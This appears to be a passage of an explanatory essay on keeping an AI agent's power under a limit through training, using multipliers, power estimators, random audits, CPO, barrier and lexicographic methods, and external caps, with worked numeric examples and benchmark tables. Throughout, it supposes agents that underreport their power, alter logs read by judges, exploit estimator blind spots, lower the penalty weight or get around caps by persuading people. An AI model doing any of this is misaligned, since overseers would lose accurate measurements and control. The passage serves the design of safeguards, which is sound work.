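This can happen even if the agent doesn't plan to deceive anyone. If its reports vary from run to run, training reinforces whatever led to the lower ones, because lower reports raise its score. Once the reports are low enough, λ falls to zero and they no longer affect the score. That removes the incentive to underreport, but it also means training has no tendency to make the reports accurate again.

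The agent can also tamper with someone else's estimate of its power, for example by altering the logs that a judge reads. Like reporting a false number, tampering becomes more rewarding as λ rises.

The most direct response is to have a separate system estimate the agent's power, and to train that system only for accuracy. The agent then no longer chooses the number that sets its penalty. But the policy is still trained against the system's estimates, so it can still exploit their errors, as in the example of the third plan, where the agent never reported anything.

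A separate estimator may also share the agent's blind spots, particularly if both are copies of one model, as the agent and the violation detector were in the CCO games. If the estimator relies on the agent's account of its own plans, the agent still controls the evidence.

Using several estimators is safer than using one, but the protection weakens as training explores more plans. If three estimators each miss 10% of dangerous plans and their errors are independent, only one dangerous plan in 1,000 gets past all three. However, if training explores 1,000 dangerous plans, it will on average find one that gets past them, and that plan will have a large advantage over the others.

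Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in many realistic settings the true loss is rarely available, or comes from a separate judge that can also make mistakes. Their software-engineering test avoided this problem because they had arranged for the flaws themselves. They could therefore adjust λ using the true loss, even though the evaluators were weak models.

### Audits

An audit is a slower, more accurate measurement of a few runs. If the program chooses the runs at random, and the agent can't predict which ones, the results are right on average. Their errors then behave like noise, and the multiplier still works with noisy measurements.

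Audits work best when they correct the penalty as well as λ. Suppose they show that the third plan's true power is 10, but the program uses this only to update λ and still penalizes the plan as if its power were 3. λ now rises by 0.30 at each iterate that follows the third plan. The narrow plan scores 6 − 2λ and the third plan 9.5 − 3λ, so the narrow plan doesn't overtake it until λ reaches 3.5. But both plans score below zero once λ passes 3.17, so doing nothing becomes the best choice before the narrow plan can take the lead. The agent follows the third plan in 40% of runs and does nothing in the rest. Its true average power is 4, as the designer wanted, but its average reward is only 3.8.

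If the designer also corrects the estimator, so that the third plan's penalty is based on a power of 10, the broad plan beats it at every λ. The agent then returns to the original mixture, which earns 7 with the same average power.

Audits can miss a hidden plan that the agent rarely uses, and using it once may be enough to do lasting harm. If the agent uses the plan in 1% of runs, an audit of 100 random runs has a 37% chance of missing it, and it takes about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

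They can also be slow. Overman and Bayati prove that if the program learns every loss at most D actions late, the "+ 1" in their bound becomes "+ D + 1". If results in the two-plan example arrive up to 50 runs late, the bound on average power rises from 4 + 70/n to 4 + 570/n. After 1,000 runs, the bound is 4.57 instead of 4.07. A late result is therefore much less harmful in the long run than a biased one, as long as it arrives and the agent hasn't kept the power it gained in the meantime.

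### Removing the reward for changing the measurement

A designer can also try to train the agent so that it gains nothing by altering the estimator. If the agent plans ahead, one option is to evaluate every plan with the current estimator. If a plan has a power of 10 and would alter the estimator to read 0 afterwards, the current estimator still scores it as 10, so the alteration brings no benefit. This only works if the current estimator estimates the plan's power correctly.

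Another option, *decoupled approval*, separates the action the agent takes from the action the estimator rates. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between an ordinary action and one that lowers every reading by 4, and both have a true power of 5. If the estimator rates the action the agent takes, the readings are 5 and 1, so training favours the action that interferes. Under decoupled approval, the program independently draws a second action for the estimator to rate instead. The action the agent takes lowers the reading half of the time, whichever action the estimator rates. Both actions therefore have an average reading of 3, and training favours neither. This relies on the interference affecting all readings equally, because an agent that could lower the readings for one particular action would still benefit.

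Decoupling protects the choice between actions, but not λ. The average reading in this example is 3, below the limit of 4, so λ falls, even though true power is 5 and λ should rise. As Wu and colleagues observed about critics, a correct ranking is enough for choosing actions, but updating λ correctly requires estimates at the right level.

The multiplier also gives the agent a reason to interfere with its power readings that a fixed weight doesn't. Ordinary training treats λ as a constant during each policy update, so the agent isn't rewarded for lowering it later. That may change if λ keeps updating after deployment and the agent learns to maximise its penalised reward over a long period. Each low reading then reduces the penalty on future power, which gives the agent a reason to lower λ. A designer could prevent this by scoring the agent with a penalty weight that its readings can't change,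 but the weight would then no longer adjust to the agent's behaviour.

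## When would a hard limit or a strict order of priorities work better?

A multiplier penalizes power, but a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. Keeping an AI system from interfering with its off-switch seems to require a hard limit that applies however large the reward is.

Dual ascent can offset a larger reward by raising the penalty weight λ, but only after the agent has broken the limit. If the broad plan earns 100 instead of 10, λ rises from 0.5 to 11.75, and in the long run the agent gains no more power on average from the extra reward.

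Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle, with a cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. Under an ordinary multiplier, λ, the robot roughly kept to the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned how to run. Its cost then spiked, because λ had adjusted to a robot that couldn't run. For a simpler robot, the researchers tried starting λ at 1,000. That robot kept to the limit but could lose a lot of reward by doing so. They doubt that a high start works in general, since λ may have fallen by the time the agent learns something new. An agent's long record of modest power is therefore weak evidence that its power will stay modest after it learns a new skill.

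The other weakness is that λ rises without end when no policy meets the limit. The agent then ignores reward and minimises power, whatever that does to the task. A ceiling on λ prevents this, and *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) assumes one in its convergence analysis. But a ceiling brings back the original objection. Suppose the agent must follow one of the two plans and λ can't exceed 10. At λ = 10, the broad plan that earns 100 scores 0 and the narrow plan scores −14, so the agent keeps following the broad plan indefinitely.

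### Updates that stay near the limit

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues propose, checks each policy update against the limit before making it. After each batch of runs, the program:

1. Estimates how reward and cost would change if the policy changed slightly.
2. Finds the small change that raises reward most while keeping the predicted cost at or below d. "Small" means that the new action probabilities stay close to the old ones, within a *trust region* of size δ.
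3. Shrinks the step if the data suggest that it would still break the limit.
4. Ignores reward and simply lowers the cost if no small change meets the limit.

Suppose the trust region lets the probability of following the broad plan change by at most 0.1 per update. An agent that starts on the narrow plan raises that probability to 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.25, where its expected power is 4, and stops. It does the same whether the broad plan earns 10, 100 or a million. Step 2 also uses a multiplier, but the program calculates it afresh for each update. With a reward of 100, the multiplier is 11.75 as soon as the limit binds, rather than climbing for 39 iterates. Because it doesn't depend on its earlier values, it can't lag behind the cost, which removes the main cause of oscillation.

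CPO has to start from a policy that meets the limit or go through a recovery period. A policy of doing nothing would meet the limit, but a network with random starting weights will take actions. CPO also relies more on the power estimator than dual ascent does, because it has to predict how power would change under policies the agent hasn't tried. Like dual ascent, it doesn't correct a constant error in the power readings, and it allows power to reach 10 in a quarter of runs.

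The guarantee is looser than it sounds. After an update, the cost is at most:

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest expected change in future cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400 times ε, so if ε is 0.01 and the limit is 4, the bound allows a power of 18. The robots stayed much closer to their limits than this worst case. Achiam and colleagues also added the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost, as a safety margin, and this made up for most of the remaining error.

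*Barrier methods* make the price infinite at the limit. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, add a logarithm to the objective, which in simplified form becomes:

J_R + (1/t) log(d − J_C)

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches d. The implied penalty per unit of cost is 1/(t(d − J_C)), which has no upper bound, so no reward can outweigh it. With t = 20, the agent in the original two-plan example settles at a power of 3.9 and a reward of 6.95, which is 0.05 below the best possible reward. Liu and colleagues prove that with one limit the loss is never more than 1/t.

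If the broad plan earns 100, the agent settles at about 3.996. A plan with such a high reward leaves the agent so close to the limit that a tiny measurement error can put it over. The logarithm is undefined there, so it can't guide the agent back. Stooke and colleagues similarly point out that barrier methods typically assume the policy is already within the limit, an assumption that may fail with random starting weights or noisy costs.

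### How these methods compare in tests

The early results conflict. In the 2017 tests, CPO held the cost near the limit in every task, while the multiplier often corrected too much or too little. In 2019, Liu and colleagues reported that their barrier method beat both. In a separate comparison on Safety Gym that year, simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better.

These are now history, and Belouadah and colleagues give a more recent comparison. They also propose a method of their own, CSPO, which keeps dual ascent but adds an immediate correction whenever the cost is over the limit:

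effective λ = λ + α × excess / (slope of the cost)²

The slope measures how much the cost changes when the policy's parameters change. Where the slope is steep, a small correction is enough, and a larger one would overshoot. The coefficient α sets how strong the correction is.

The table shows reward, then cost, on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. The results come from the last 100 epochs of training and five seeds. C-TRPO combines a trust region with a barrier.

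| Method | CarButton | CarGoal | PointButton | PointGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiplier | 0.5, 25.8 | 27.7, 26.8 | 9.1, 24.1 | 21.8, 22.0 |
| PID multiplier | −1.4, 32.7 | 6.2, 24.6 | 1.4, 24.0 | 6.4, 25.1 |
| CPO | 0.9, 33.3 | 26.7, 27.4 | 7.0, 25.0 | 22.6, 26.9 |
| C-TRPO | 0.7, 34.8 | 23.1, 28.3 | 6.5, 28.9 | 19.3, 24.8 |
| IPO | 1.1, 34.7 | 27.4, 27.1 | 7.9, 28.6 | 23.4, 27.5 |
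| CSPO | 0.7, 23.4 | 27.1, 24.0 | 10.2, 24.4 | 23.8, 23.7 |

CPO and the barrier methods, designed to stay within the limit, broke it more often here than the ordinary multiplier did. IPO ended above 25 in all four tasks. But in five tasks where robots must run without going too fast, C-TRPO stayed under the limit in all five, and the ordinary multiplier in only three. CSPO did best at navigation, but it is the researchers' own method, and they set α separately for the two kinds of task.

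Averages taken late in training don't measure violations early in training. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that their correction depends on accurate slope estimates, which become noisy when costs are rare. They leave delayed or noisy costs to future work. An estimate of power is likely to have all of these problems.

### Safety first, reward second

A *lexicographic* order ranks policies by safety first and uses reward only to break ties, so no amount of reward can outweigh any difference in safety. A dictionary sorts words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

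Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) train agents with a strict order of priorities in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. In one version, the agent learns separate Q-values for safety and reward. In each state, it discards every action whose safety value is more than a small tolerance τ below the best, then picks the remaining action with the highest reward value.

A strict order on power itself would be useless in the two-plan example. Doing nothing has a power of 0 and the narrow plan has a power of 2, so the agent would always do nothing. The designer can fix this by ranking policies on power above 4 in each run. Doing nothing and the narrow plan then tie at zero, and the agent chooses the narrow plan for its higher reward. Skalse and colleagues see an advantage in not requiring people to know in advance what level of safety is attainable. For power, the designer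 still has to set a limit, because the lowest attainable power usually comes from doing nothing.

A strict order is also sensitive to small estimation errors. If two plans have the same true power but the estimator scores one 0.01 higher, the agent must reject that plan however useful it is. The tolerance τ prevents this, but the slack it allows can add up to a loss of τ/(1 − γ) over a run. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.04 per decision could allow 4 extra units of discounted power cost.

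The strict order also doesn't protect anyone during training. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms guarantee a safe final policy, but not safe learning. The proof for the version with Q-values requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, which would include taking control of the equipment. A second version, for policies that learn gradually, first improves safety and then improves reward while keeping safety within τ of the level it reached. It enforces that condition with Lagrange multipliers, so it could have the same delay and oscillation that they do.

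In the 2022 tests, the gradual version was about as safe as the multiplier method of Tessler and colleagues in a grid with unsafe squares, and it earned more reward. In a driving task through dense traffic, agents trained with every method crashed about as often as a random driver, but they still learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. It would be the wrong way for a limit on power to fail, because an agent that couldn't learn restraint would still become more effective.

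### Weights that reward cannot outbid

A finite penalty weight can work like a strict priority if reward has an upper limit. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses this to design a *corrigible* agent, one that lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent has five scores, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The low-impact score is a version of AUP that relies on the agent's beliefs, because the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

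Nayebi adds the scores together with fixed weights. He keeps the task score between −B and B, so it can change by at most 2B. If c is the smallest impact penalty that counts as a violation, weighting impact more than 2B/c times as heavily as the task ensures that no gain in task score can outweigh a violation.

If no plan in the two-plan example can earn more than 100 points, no plan can earn over 94 more than the narrow one. As before, a penalty on power above 4 needs a weight of 15.67 to rule out the broad plan. To rule out a plan that also earns 100 but has a power of 4.1, the penalty needs a weight of 940. At that weight, if the estimator estimates a power of exactly 4 as 4.01, the agent loses 9.4 points, which is more than the 6 points the narrow plan earns.

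Nayebi also bounds the probability of failure when the agent learns its scores imperfectly. For a single decision, this probability is at most ε(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃), where the Δ's are the margins by which safety outweighs everything below it and ε combines errors in planning and in the learned scores. With margins of 10 and ε = 0.5, the bound is 15%. Multiplying all the weights by ten would not help by itself, because it would also multiply the effect of errors in the learned scores by ten.

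Over many steps, an agent might accept a small violation now to gain many rewards later. Nayebi's theorem for this case requires each margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by B. But the margin for impact can't exceed the impact weight, and the three higher priorities each have a larger weight, so the sum is more than four times the impact weight. Taken as stated, the conditions can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means a reward one step away counts for less than a ninth as much as an immediate one. The single-step result avoids this restriction, but under its best policy the agent asks a person for approval every time, so much of the restraint comes from that person.

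### Caps outside the agent

In the circle task, Achiam and colleagues put no physical walls around the safe zone. The robot could always cross the line, and only its cost rose. A cap enforced outside the agent is a wall. A separate program controls access to some resource and handles each request in three steps:

1. The agent asks for something, such as a payment, a password or an hour of computing.
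2. The program checks the request against a list of permissions, or adds it to a running total.
3. If the request isn't on the list, or would take the total over the cap, the program refuses it.

Suppose power in the two-plan example is the number of machines that the agent controls. A cap of 4 machines rules out the broad plan from the first run, however much reward it earns. The cap also avoids the oscillation and early burst of violations that come with tuning λ. If the running total carries over from one run to the next, the cap also limits what the agent can accumulate across runs.

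The cap doesn't require an estimate of power while the agent runs, but someone has to decide beforehand which resources bring power. An agent that persuades an official to act for it may use almost no money or computing. Stooke and colleagues note that designers sometimes can't directly limit actions or states, so agents have to learn to avoid hazards.

Training under a cap also does nothing to reduce the agent's incentive to get around it. If the broad plan earns 100, getting around the cap is worth 94 points, so the cap has to hold against an agent that would gain a lot by breaking it. Under a multiplier at λ = 11.75, by contrast, the broad plan scores no better than the narrow one, provided the readings are accurate.

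Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever do something catastrophic. Enforcing a cap of four machines doesn't require such a prediction, because it only means refusing a fifth. But the proof does mean that no general test can certify what agents will do with the four they are allowed. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, and Nayebi suggests combining partial guarantees with layers of incentives, detection and response.

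### What a multiplier does better

Dual ascent adds one line to an ordinary training program, while CPO has to solve a small optimisation problem and search for a safe step size at every update. Training with a multiplier can also start from a policy that breaks the limit and bring it back within the limit, as long as training can find a policy that complies. The multiplier, λ, also gives the designer a measure of the reward lost to the limit, which a cap does not.

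A multiplier also lets the agent use more power when power is worth more. If the broad plan earns 100 points, the mixture under a multiplier earns 29.5 on average, while an agent whose power is capped at 4 in every run earns 6. The extra 23.5 points may be worth having if people can undo whatever happens in a run with a power of 10. Otherwise, the designer should choose the cap.

### A cap with a multiplier beneath it

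A hard limit and a multiplier can work together. Suppose an outside program caps every run at 6 machines, and a multiplier keeps average power at 4. The full broad plan is impossible, but a shortened version with 6 machines earns 8. The agent does best by following the narrow plan in half of its runs and the shortened plan in the other half. It earns 7 on average, the same as with the original mixture, but its most powerful runs have a power of 6 instead of 10.

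The cap makes each violation smaller but doesn't reduce the total excess. If the full plan earns 100 and the shortened one 53, λ still has to climb to 11.75. Each iterate on the shortened plan exceeds the limit by 2 instead of 6, so the climb takes 117 iterates instead of 39, and the total excess is 234 either way. Smaller violations over a longer climb are better if harm rises steeply with power, but if every unit of power does the same harm, the cap has no benefit during the climb.

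The cap has to be above the multiplier's limit. If both are 4, no run can exceed the limit, so λ falls to zero and the multiplier has no effect. The combination suits a system that sometimes needs a generous allowance, such as one that books meeting rooms on some days and runs a warehouse on others. The cap must be high enough for the warehouse work, and the multiplier discourages the agent from using the full allowance when there is little to gain.

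A cap can also catch some of the estimator's mistakes. If the agent finds a plan that takes 10 machines and the estimator puts its power at only 3, the multiplier will not rise because no violation is measured, but the outside program will still refuse the seventh machine. Many refusals while λ stays low would suggest that the estimator is missing something. This works only if the designer counts the cap's resources separately from the power estimate, and neither safeguard would detect an agent that gained its influence by persuading people.
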